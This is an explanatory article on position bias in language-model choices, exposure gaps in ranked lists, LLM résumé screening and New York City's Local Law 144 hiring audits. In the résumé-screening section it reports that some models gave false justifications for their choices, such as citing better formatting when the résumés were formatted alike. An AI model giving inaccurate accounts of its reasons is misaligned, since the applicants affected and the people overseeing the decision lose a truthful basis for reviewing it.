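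Some models show very little position bias. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a June audit, found that on average models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second rather than first, and 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth. Most models were close to neutral. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, which favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

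### Shuffling the options

A developer can give a model the same options in several orders and combine the answers. Each order can go in a new request with no trace of the earlier ones, so the model reads the list as if for the first time. A person who had already read the list could not do this. If every option appears equally often in each position, no option gains an overall advantage from its position, whichever position the model favours.

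Shuffling the list once for each customer takes less computation than shuffling it several times, but achieves less. Sellers share the advantage of position because each gets the good places equally often. However, each customer's purchase still depends partly on one random order.

Averaging can also hide a bias without removing it. Suppose an agent always picks the first of two products. Over both orders, each product wins half the time, so the agent appears to find them equally good even though it never compared them. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn against reading a 50 percent result as indifference. Developers can avoid this mistake by also measuring the flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the order does.

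*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues, who averaged a model's probabilities over every rotation of the list and corrected for its preference for certain labels. The flip rate fell from 0.33 to 0.14 in one case and 0.18 in another, so some answers still changed. The tasks had 20 options, so the model had to read the list 20 times for each decision.

A developer can accept only the choices that stay the same when the list is reordered. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images and picked the first one 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent expected by chance. Its choice stayed the same in every order for only 46 percent of the prompts. On those prompts, its advantage over random selection was more than twice as large as on the full set. A shopping agent could use this test to decide when to let its user choose.

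Shuffling also handles interactions between options poorly. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that reordering 20 options changed 17.8 percent of answers from Qwen3-8B and 11 percent from Gemma 4 12B. The researchers then moved only the options that each model had judged implausible when considering them separately. This still changed 15.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6 percent of Gemma 4 12B's. A preference for certain positions cannot explain those changes, because the serious candidates stayed in place. The researchers' method removes the implausible options before the model compares the rest.

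An agent can avoid order effects by judging each item in a separate request, as *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) did with yes-or-no questions about search results. The model never sees the other items, so their order cannot affect its answer. Tied items will still keep the order they came in unless the developer breaks ties at random. The model also cannot compare two close candidates directly.

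None of these methods helps an agent that accepts the first proposal before the others arrive. The agent would have to wait, for instance until a fixed deadline, and then compare the proposals in shuffled order.

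## How a small score gap becomes a large exposure gap

When a system sorts people by score, a group that scores 4 percent lower on average can receive 45 percent less exposure. Calculating the exposure gap requires only the order of the list and an attention curve.

### The exposure formulas

In summation notation, the exposure of item i is:

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) · v(j)

Suppose every employer looks at first place and half look at third. An applicant who comes first in a quarter of searches and third in the rest has an exposure of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. Five in eight employers who run the search will see that applicant.

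For a group G with n members, it is:

Exposure(G) = (1/n) · Σ Exposure(i), summed over the members of G

Taking the mean makes groups of different sizes comparable. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, measures unfairness between two groups as the difference between their means instead of the ratio.

These formulas assume that attention depends only on position. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) point out that this assumption can fail when one item looks very different from its neighbours, such as a heavily cited paper in academic search results. Such an item gets more attention than its position would predict, so the formulas underestimate its exposure.

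### Three men and three women

In Singh and Joachims's example, the applicants for a software job are three men with relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with relevances of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The system sorts them by relevance, which puts all the men above all the women.

The example assumes that the share of employers who look at position j is v(j) = 1/log2(1 + j). In third place, log2(4) is 2, so half of the employers look at the person there. The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality. It is a convention, not a measurement of how employers read, and Singh and Joachims note that a designer can substitute measured values.

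| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's mean exposure is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.71. The women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) / 3, or 0.39. The exposure ratio is 0.39 / 0.71, or 0.55. If 1,000 employers run the search, about 710 see the average man and about 390 see the average woman.

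The women's average relevance is 0.76 and the men's is 0.79. If exposure were proportional to relevance, the average woman would get about 4 percent less exposure than the average man, but sorting by relevance gives her 45 percent less.

Singh and Joachims write that the women get "30% less exposure", which does not match their own curve. They probably mean a gap in percentage points rather than a 30 percent reduction per person. The men get 64.5 percent of the total exposure and the women 35.5 percent, a gap of 29 points. Mean exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, a gap of 32 points.

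The same paper later divides each group's exposure by its average relevance and finds that the men get 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. This is consistent with the 45 percent figure, because dividing the relevance ratio of 0.96 by the exposure ratio of 0.55 gives about 1.75.

The gap in clicks is slightly larger. Under the examination model, the chance of a click averages 56 percent for the men and 30 percent for the women. The average woman gets 47 percent fewer clicks, because she is both less visible and slightly less relevant.

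Large differences in exposure also arise within each group. The first man gets twice as much exposure as the third, although their relevances differ by only 0.02. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that equalising exposure between groups can leave such differences in place.

### Why the size of the score gap doesn't matter

Sorting uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the men scored 0.7803, 0.7802 and 0.7801, and the women 0.7800, 0.7799 and 0.7798. The average gap would be 0.0003 instead of 0.03, but the order would be the same, so the exposure ratio would still be 0.55.

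The ratio also stays the same when the gap is huge. In another version of the example, Singh and Joachims give the men relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The average woman is now about one fortieth as relevant as the average man but still gets 55 percent as much exposure, far more than she would get if exposure were proportional to relevance. With this curve, placing all the women last magnifies their disadvantage if their average relevance is more than 55 percent of the men's and reduces it if their average relevance is lower than that.

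The women hold the bottom three places, so 0.55 is the lowest ratio that any order of three men and three women can give them under this curve. If men and women alternate, with a man first, the ratio rises to 0.75. It stays below 1 because the man in each pair is one place higher, and first place gets much more exposure than second.

The most even fixed order puts one group in first, fifth and sixth place and the other in second, third and fourth, but the second group still gets only 90 percent as much exposure as the first. Equal exposure for these six people therefore requires showing different orders in different searches. Singh and Joachims use a linear program to choose how often to show each order.

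### Steeper and flatter attention curves

The size of the exposure gap depends heavily on how quickly attention falls. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) lists three common ways of weighting positions: the logarithmic curve, 1/j, and equal weight down to a cut-off with none below it. The table applies these and several others to the six applicants. In the curve that halves at each step, half of the people who look at one applicant go on to the next.

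| How employers read the list | Exposure ratio, men first | Exposure ratio, alternating with a man first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads all six | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half read all six, half follow the logarithmic curve | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic curve, 1/log2(1 + j) | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Viewing times from Wu and colleagues' pages with links only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1/j | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Attention halves at each step | 0.125 | 0.50 |
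| Everyone reads the first three and stops | 0 | 0.50 |

The row based on Wu and colleagues' eye tracking uses the first six links' shares of viewing time. It is only a rough guide to how recruiters would behave, because viewing time differs from the share of people who look, and the higher links were probably also better. But it suggests that the logarithmic curve researchers often use may understate the gap on an ordinary search page.

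The last row shows why reading further does not always help. Employers who read exactly three profiles give all three equal attention, so a near-tie between first and second place has no effect on exposure, but a tiny score difference between third and fourth place determines whether they see a person at all. The recruiters at Jobindex, who view about 106 CVs per job, would read all six applicants. In a list of several hundred, though, they would miss many people who scored almost as well as those they saw.

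When attention falls gradually down the list, near-ties matter less towards the bottom. On the logarithmic curve, second place gets 37 percent less attention than first, while 51st place gets only 0.5 percent less than 50th. Thumbtack's measured curve flattened in the same way.

### When the groups' scores overlap

The example is extreme because every man ranks above every woman. When the groups' scores overlap, men and women appear throughout the list and the exposure gap is usually smaller. The next table uses the logarithmic curve and shows the result of adding the same amount to each woman's score and sorting the list again.

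| Added to each woman's score | Women's average minus men's | Order (M = man, W = woman) | Women's exposure divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | M M M W W W | 0.55 |
| 0.015 | −0.015 | M M W M W W | 0.60 |
| 0.025 | −0.005 | M W M W M W | 0.75 |
| 0.035 | +0.005 | W M W M W M | 1.33 |
| 0.045 | +0.015 | W W M W M M | 1.66 |
| 0.055 | +0.025 | W W W M M M | 1.82 |

The ratio changes in jumps, because exposure changes only when two people swap places. The largest jump comes when the women's scores go from slightly below the men's to slightly above. At that point, an increase of 0.01 in each woman's score raises the ratio from 0.75 to 1.33. In large groups with overlapping scores, each swap has much less effect on the averages.

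A small, consistent error in the scores can therefore reverse which group gets more exposure. If a system underrated each woman by 0.035, its ranking would give the women 45 percent less exposure than the men, whereas accurate scores would put a woman first and give the women a third more.

### Near-ties and scoring errors

Systems estimate scores from limited data, so the order of two people with nearly equal scores may be little better than a guess. Singh and colleagues give the example of two items with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars, each from ten reviews. If individual reviews typically differ from an item's true average by about one star, and there is no other information, the chance that the first item is really better is only about 59 percent. With 1,000 reviews each, it would be almost 99 percent. Sorting by average rating always puts the first item on top in both cases.

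The third man's relevance of 0.78 and the first woman's of 0.77 would be even harder to tell apart. If a system estimated each figure by asking a random sample of employers whether the applicant suited them, about 13,400 employers would have to judge each applicant before the 0.01 gap exceeded the usual 95 percent margin of error.

Singh and colleagues propose that if one item has a given chance of being at least as good as another, the system should treat it at least as well at least that often. The item with 3.8 stars and ten reviews has about a 41 percent chance of being better, so it should come first in about 41 percent of searches.

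Singh and Joachims's 2018 objection to the sorted list was different. They argued that a fixed order could be unfair even when the scores were exact, because a tiny difference in relevance produced a large difference in exposure. On the 2021 paper's view, ranking people by merit would be fair if the system knew everyone's merit exactly, however small the differences. Collecting better data could therefore solve the problem on the 2021 view, but could still leave an unfair exposure gap on the 2018 view.

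An accurate score can also reflect unfair preferences. Singh and Joachims note that the 0.03 gap between the men's and women's scores could exist because 3 percent of employers are biased against women. More data about employers' choices would then confirm the gap but not make it fairer.

Random errors can even out if they differ from search to search. But software that scores a résumé the same way every time repeats its errors, so the same applicant loses each time. Errors can also affect one group more than another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives an example in which an admissions model has so little information about 2,000 minority applicants that it gives them all a score of 0.1. The college fills its places before reading any of their applications, although about 200 of these applicants are qualified.

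### How easily résumé scores change

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much a résumé's wording and layout affect its score. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates in each. Each candidate's résumé had five versions: the bulleted original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one polished in the style of an AI writing assistant, and one with the jumbled text that document conversion can produce. An automatic check removed the few versions that changed the facts.

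Six small open language models scored each résumé separately, so candidate order could not influence the scores. Chen and Xiao then compared every pair of candidates for the same job. Presenting both candidates in a new style changed the result in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes turned a tie into a preference or a preference into a tie.

Only about a fifth of the pairs had candidates at the same level, so at least some of the changes involved people with clearly different qualifications. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78 percent of the unequal pairs, yet restyling changed 29.6 percent of its comparisons. Some of the changes corrected an earlier mistake. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters and were far less capable than the best current systems.

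Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested some larger models on pairs of candidates in which one had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. The models could choose a candidate or decline to choose. When the stronger candidate had three extra qualifications, GPT-5 chose that candidate in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. With one extra qualification, the range fell to 83 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, at 99 percent with three extra qualifications and 87 to 93 percent with one.

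In about nine out of ten of its errors, each of the two models declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Declining is cautious if a person then reviews the case. But two people cannot share a place in an ordinary ranked list, so software that produces one must still place one above the other. Castleman and colleagues note that many hiring systems do not let the model abstain.

When the candidates were equally qualified, the correct answer was to decline to choose. Most of the models declined in fewer than 90 percent of pairs when the résumés contained signs of race or gender. Some gave false reasons for their choice, such as saying one résumé was better formatted when the two were formatted similarly. These were 2025 models or older, and the results do not show how often newer ones do the same.

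### Exact ties

Rounding can turn near-ties into exact ties. If a system rounds the six applicants' scores to one decimal place, all six become 0.8, and the sorting software has to order them by something else.

Many sorting programs leave tied items in the order they arrived in. If the database lists the men first, the women's exposure ratio is again 0.55, even with no difference in score. The original order might depend on when people applied or how the software numbered their files. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) cites work by Cabanac and colleagues in which breaking ties by document identifier changed the results of search engine tests.

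Ties matter most at a cut-off. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) explains that when a system keeps only the top k items, an arbitrary order among tied candidates can decide which of them it keeps. Breaking ties at random in each search would at least give tied applicants the same chance of being kept.

### People left out before ranking

A person who never enters the ranking has no chance of appearing in any position, so every P(i, j) in the formula is zero and the person gets no exposure. For example, a qualified LinkedIn member whom Talent Search leaves out of its initial pool gets no exposure from that search.

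Search engines often use a similar process, in which a fast program selects documents that match the query and a slower, more accurate one reorders them. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024), in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, point out that the second program never scores documents that the first one missed. If the first program finds too few documents from one group, reordering may not be able to give that group a fair share of exposure.

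*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), an audit in which 21 members of the public examined a search system, cites this work as showing that inclusion affects exposure more than position does. The claim is true for the measure Jaenich and colleagues used, but it depends on two of their choices.

First, they added up the exposure of a group's documents instead of taking the mean. Second, they used lists of 100 documents and the logarithmic curve, which falls so slowly that the top ten places hold only about 22 percent of the total exposure. Then a group with ten documents in the top ten places gets a total exposure of 4.5, while a group with fifty documents, all in the bottom half, gets 8.0.

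The comparison reverses if we use averages instead of totals, or if we use a steeper curve. Documents in the first group get an average exposure of 0.45, compared with 0.16 in the second. With the steeper curve 1/j, the first group also has the higher total, 2.9 to 0.7. A document must be in the list to get any exposure, but a place near the bottom of a long list may bring very little.

Jaenich and colleagues also developed a way to predict each group's share of exposure before the search runs, so that a designer could adjust the first stage. Their method measures how strongly the query's words feature in each group's documents. They tested it on searches of Wikipedia articles, which they grouped in five ways, such as by world region or article age. They measured error as a distance between the predicted and actual shares, with 0 meaning a perfect prediction.

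When searches used BM25, a standard keyword-matching program, Jaenich and colleagues' method had an error of 0.24 for regions, compared with 0.41 for the next best method. They suggest that a standard for practical use could be, for example, an error below 0.2. Their method met that standard for three of the five groupings but not for regions.

An audit can also mislead when people are excluded before the ranking. Suppose the hiring system drops the two lowest-scoring women before it ranks the six applicants. The remaining woman is still fourth, with an exposure of 0.43. An auditor who sees only the finished list would compare her with the three men and find a ratio of 0.61, which looks better than the original 0.55. When the two excluded women are counted with zero exposure, the women's mean exposure falls to 0.14 and the true ratio is 0.20.

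To find the true ratio, the auditor needs to know who was eligible as well as who appeared. Participants in Rezk and colleagues' workshops similarly wanted to see the search engine's document collection and how it ranked those documents, as well as the results.

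## Why equal average rates can hide unequal exposure

An average rate weights every member of a group equally, but readers give most of their attention to the people at the top of a list. Two rankings can therefore have the same average rate for every group but differ greatly in how much exposure each group gets.

Suppose a system ranks 1,000 applicants and an auditor counts how many members of each group are in the top 500. If the woman in second place swaps with the man in 400th, the auditor's figures don't change, because both are still in the top half. But a recruiter who reads 25 profiles no longer sees her. The figures change only when someone moves into or out of the top 500, and few recruiters would read that far.

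The auditor's count is an exposure calculation that assumes a particular attention curve. If v(j) is 1 for the first 500 places and 0 for the rest, a group's exposure equals the share of its members in the top half. The exposure ratio then equals the impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. The test is exactly right for a recruiter who reads the top half of the applications with equal care and ignores the rest. The more a real recruiter's attention differs from this pattern, the more unequal exposure the test can miss.

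### When average scores differ slightly

Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 applicants. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but A's mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's mean. The groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen member of B outscores a randomly chosen member of A 44 percent of the time.

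The table shows how many members of each group to expect above different cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Members of A | Members of B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (5,000 people) | 2,699 | 2,301 | 0.85 |
| Top 10% (1,000 people) | 587 | 413 | 0.70 |
| Top 1% (100 people) | 63 | 37 | 0.59 |

The same scores give a ratio comfortably above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 at the median, but well below it in the top 10 percent.

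The ratio falls because the upper tail of a bell curve drops very steeply, so a small shift to the left removes a large part of it. If t is a score's distance above the midpoint between the two means, in standard deviations, the number of B members at that score for each A member is:

B / A = e^(−0.2t)

At the midpoint, the groups are equally common. For every 100 members of A, there are 82 members of B at one standard deviation above the midpoint, 67 at two, and 55 at three.

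If a recruiter reads only the first page of 25 applicants, that page will hold about 16 members of A and 9 of B on average, and B's exposure ratio will be 0.54. If only 100 people had applied, the same page would cover the top quarter, and the ratio would be about 0.78. A job with many applicants can therefore produce a larger exposure gap than one with few, even with the same software and the same difference in scores.

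### When average scores are equal

Now suppose both groups have the same mean, but the spread of A's scores is 10 percent wider. Exactly half of each group scores above the median, so the median test gives an impact ratio of 1.00.

A's wider spread puts more of its members at both ends of the list. B's impact ratio is 0.81 in the top 10 percent, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but only about 0.55 in the top 1 percent. On a first page of 25 out of 10,000, A would have 17.5 places on average and B 7.5. B's members are also less likely to be at the very bottom, but that doesn't help them if nobody reads that far or if everyone there gets the same rejection.

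The spread of scores can differ between two groups even when they are equally able. When a system has little information about someone, its best prediction is usually a score near the average. Suppose ability has the same distribution in groups A and B, but the system's information explains 60 percent of the variation in ability within A and only 50 percent within B. If the system makes the best predictions possible from that information, the spread of A's scores will be √(0.6 / 0.5), or about 1.10, times that of B's. The admissions model that gave all 2,000 minority applicants a score of 0.1 was an extreme case, in which one group's scores had no spread.

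### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City uses an average rate of this kind to regulate hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in assessing candidates. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the city's Public Advocate, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation.

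Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, if a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected. If it scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and then each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who scored above that median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, and must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

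A scoring tool that produced the first pair of bell curves would get an impact ratio of 0.85, and one that produced the second pair would get a perfect 1.00. The problem is smaller for selection tools. If the software chose the top 10 percent, the audit would report the selection rates at that cutoff, and the first pair would get 0.70. The rule does not account for the order of the people selected.

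The city originally proposed comparing the groups' mean scores. For the six applicants for the software job, that test would have given the women a ratio of 0.96. The median test that replaced it is an improvement in this case. It gives the women a ratio of zero, because all three men score above the median and all three women score below it. A ratio of means also depends on where the scale starts. Averages of 60 and 50 give a ratio of 0.83, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the ratio rises to 0.94 although the ranking stays the same.

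In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on invented and real scores. In one invented example, both groups had a mean of 50, and both versions stayed at 1 as the researchers gradually narrowed one group's spread and widened the other's. In another, one group's scores clustered around 50 and the other's around 20 and 80. Both versions again gave 1, although a high enough cutoff would have selected only members of the second group.

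The real data came from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. It supplied scores and group labels for 77,460 candidates. Filippi and colleagues checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, using 0.8 as the threshold. In four of these 20 comparisons, the median test and the real pass mark gave different results on whether the tool was fair to at least one group. In three of those, the median test missed a gap that appeared at the pass mark.

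Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff. An auditor could then report the average of these ratios, or the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. But both measures give every cutoff equal weight, so they still reflect little of what happens at the top of the list. For the first pair of bell curves, the average ratio would be about 0.84, almost the same as at the median, because the top 1 percent contributes only a hundredth of it. The share of cutoffs would be a better measure, since only about 68 percent would pass. Filippi and colleagues note that an auditor who knows roughly how many candidates an employer will reject can give more weight to the relevant cutoffs.

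Audits can also combine data from several employers. Those employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). If women rank low for engineering jobs and high for nursing jobs, the combined rate may look equal even though men and women were ranked unequally for both. The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover a recruiter's search of a database of people who haven't, such as a typical LinkedIn search.

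### The four-fifths threshold and the law's status

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Employers must publish their ratios, but according to the department's guidance, the law does not require them to act on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply. People often compare these audits with the federal four-fifths rule, which is not part of the city's law.

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain this rule. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's summary of the commission's agenda, lists a final rule to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review notes that an agenda states intent and does not change existing law. Local Law 144 has never had a threshold, so withdrawing the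 guidelines would not remove one from it.

A separate federal proposal could affect the city's audits more directly. The auditors must use the race, ethnicity and sex categories from the EEO-1, a yearly federal workforce report. In July 2026, ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* reported that the Trump administration wanted to stop requiring these reports. The law firm Seyfarth explains that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2–1 vote only started the process, and that the requirement stays until a final rule removes it.

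New York City has struggled to enforce its AI hiring law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

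Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to be more aggressive in its enforcement in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement alone would lead to more audits but would not change what they measure. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 audits and objected that the required figures do not reflect how employers use the tools.

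### A test of average gaps on language models

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether average scores can predict which groups lose out when a language model chooses among candidates. An allocational harm is the unfair loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job interview.

The researchers tested ten open models on two tasks. In the first, a model judged whether a résumé fitted one of four jobs, and its confidence in answering "yes" served as the score. They varied the names on the résumés to suggest eight combinations of race and gender. They then simulated many rounds of hiring, each with one candidate from every group, and selected the candidates with the highest scores. In the second task, models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

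For each group, the researchers compared several bias measures with the actual gap in selection rates. One was the difference in average score from a reference group, which was white men for the résumés and native speakers for the essays. Another was the rank-biserial correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. Among all pairs with one member from each group, it is the share in which the first group's member scores higher minus the share in which the second group's member does.

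For résumés, the average gap had a correlation of only 0.13 with the selection gap, too weak to distinguish from no relationship, while the rank-based measure had a correlation of 0.86. Two measures of the overall difference between score distributions did no better than the average gap. For essays, the correlations were 0.89 for the average gap and 0.94 for the rank-based measure.

Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores explains the difference between the tasks. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while résumé scores bunched towards the high end, with a long tail of low ones. A few very low scores can change a group's average a lot without affecting who gets selected. Tiny differences among the high scores can decide who gets selected but barely change the average.

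A company that uses the average gap to choose between models could pick a more biased one. When the researchers ranked the ten résumé screeners from least to most biased, the average gap often made the more biased models look fairer.

The rank-based measure has a weakness too, because it gives a pair at the bottom of the list as much weight as a pair at the top. For the bell curves with equal means and different spreads, each group wins half of the pairs, so the measure is zero despite the gap in the top 1 percent. The measure worked well in an experiment with one candidate per group in each round, but it may not work as well for a page of 25 drawn from thousands. The experiment also used models that were small or old by current standards.

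### Why the group level matters

In any ranking, some people finish below others who are just as good. Over many lists, these losses can even out for an individual, but a gap shared by a group recurs in each list.

Suppose two equally good applicants compete for first and second place in a series of lists. On the logarithmic curve, first place gives 1 unit of exposure and second place gives 0.63. If a coin toss decides the order of each list, then after 100 lists one applicant will typically be about 3.7 units ahead, out of roughly 82 units each. As the number of lists grows, the gap shrinks as a share of the total.

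Suppose that one applicant belongs to a group whose members come first in only 45 percent of such contests. The expected loss after 100 lists is also 3.7 units, so this applicant could easily mistake it for bad luck. After 10,000 lists, luck would typically account for about 37 units and the group disadvantage for 369. Few people will appear in 10,000 lists, but a group of 1,000 people who each appear in ten will together reach that total. The group's average can therefore reveal a disadvantage that none of its members could prove from their own results.

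Good and bad luck cannot even out across lists if the same software repeats its errors in each one. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a version of this problem in résumé summaries. They had four language models write nearly a million summaries for employers, changing only the applicant's name between otherwise identical résumés.

Across the eight race and gender groups, average length varied by less than one word in summaries of about 100 words, and average sentiment varied by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the models sometimes described the same person's suitability quite differently under a different name, mainly in a small number of extreme cases. In a simulation where another language model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these differences made the decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group.

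An exposure ratio between groups would probably miss this too, since the gains and losses cancel out within each group. To find it, an auditor would have to compare what happens to the same résumé under different names.

### Comparing the measures on one list

Eight applicants, four from each group, have these scores:

- Group A: 0.88, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.72
- Group B: 0.83, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77

Both groups average 0.80, but A's scores are more spread out, as with the bell curves. Sorting by score therefore gives the order A A B B B B A A. The next table applies the common measures to this list.

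| Measure | Result for B |
|---|---|
| Mean score compared with A | 1.00 |
| Share above the median compared with A | 1.00 |
| Share of the first two places | 0% |
| Share of the first four places | 50% |
| Share of the first six places | 67% |
| Prefix measure (0 means balance at every point) | 0.43 |
| Pairs in which the member of B ranks above the member of A | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs in which the member of B ranks below a less relevant member of A | 0 |
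| Exposure ratio, logarithmic curve | 0.73 |
| Exposure ratio, 1/j | 0.54 |

The top-k share is the fraction of the first k places that a group holds. It is easy to understand and suits a fixed-length shortlist that someone will read in full. But here B has no places when k is two, its fair share when k is four, and more than its fair share when k is six. The measure also ignores order within the first k places. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, note that groups can have balanced shares of a list and still differ in visibility.

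A prefix measure avoids choosing a single k by comparing the mix of groups with a target in the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. It then combines the differences, with more weight on the early places. The table's figure of 0.43 comes from a version that Geyik and colleagues developed for LinkedIn. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here in bits. Putting all of A above all of B would give 0.68. The lowest possible value for this list is 0.27, because the first place can go to only one group and so can't be balanced. The measure doesn't show which group is ahead, so the figure would be the same if A and B traded places throughout.

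Pairwise measures compare a member of one group with a member of the other. B's member ranks higher in half of the pairs in this list, so a simple count shows no bias. Other versions count only errors, in which a more relevant person ranks below a less relevant one from the other group. If the auditor accepts the scores as correct, any list sorted by score has no such errors, however unequal the exposure. An auditor can therefore use these versions to detect rankings that depart from merit, but not to detect when small differences in merit bring large differences in attention.

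Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, point out that the usual pairwise measures treat all positions as if readers visited them equally often. They propose giving an error more weight when the wrongly favoured person is near the top. Their measure can also count ties, so it detects a system that always breaks ties in favour of one group.

The exposure ratio is the most direct measure of whether readers see the two groups equally. On the logarithmic curve, A's average exposure is 0.57 and B's is 0.42. A's average is higher because its members hold the first two places, and the exposure they gain there outweighs the low exposure of its two members at the bottom. Because the groups' average scores are equal, B gets less than its share under both equal exposure and merit-proportional exposure.

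Judging any of these results also requires a target, and targets often conflict. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) lists equal shares, shares that match the whole collection, and shares that match the relevant items. Suppose women make up 20 percent of applicants and 30 percent of qualified applicants, and hold three of the first ten places. Their share of those places is less than an equal share, more than their share of all applicants, and the same as their share of qualified applicants.

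### Limits of exposure measures

Auditors often have to assume an attention curve, and their choice can reverse the result. If every reader of the list of eight looked at exactly four people, B's exposure ratio would be 1.00. If every reader looked at exactly six, it would be 2.00, and A would be at a disadvantage. An auditor without a measured curve should report results for several plausible curves and state whether the conclusion changes. Comparing average rates has the same problem, because the median test also assumes a curve, and one that is unlikely for most lists.

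Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and New York does not allow auditors to guess them from names or other data. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing group labels could conceal many violations of the four-fifths rule. Kırnap and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where labels are available but expensive. They label a sample of items, choosing more from near the top, where exposure is greatest, and correct for the uneven sampling. Average rates also require labels, but a few missing labels matter more when the measure depends heavily on the first ten places.

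Biased scores can make an exposure gap look deserved. Suppose group B gets 73 percent as much exposure as group A, and its average score is 75 percent of A's. The ratio of these figures is 0.97, so the gap is almost fully justified under the merit-proportional standard. But if the groups are equally relevant and the scores underrate B, the whole 27 percent gap is undeserved. Pairwise measures that count errors have the same weakness. The equal-exposure standard avoids it by ignoring scores, but it treats real differences in relevance as bias.

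Small samples also make the gap hard to detect. In the first pair of bell curves, the average page of 25 had 16 members of A and 9 of B. But if the groups had equal chances, B would still get nine places or fewer on about 11 percent of pages, so one such page is weak evidence of unequal chances. An auditor would need about four pages, each from a separate pool of applicants, to have a good chance of detecting the gap. The median test can measure its own gap very precisely because it uses all 10,000 applicants, but that gap is less relevant.

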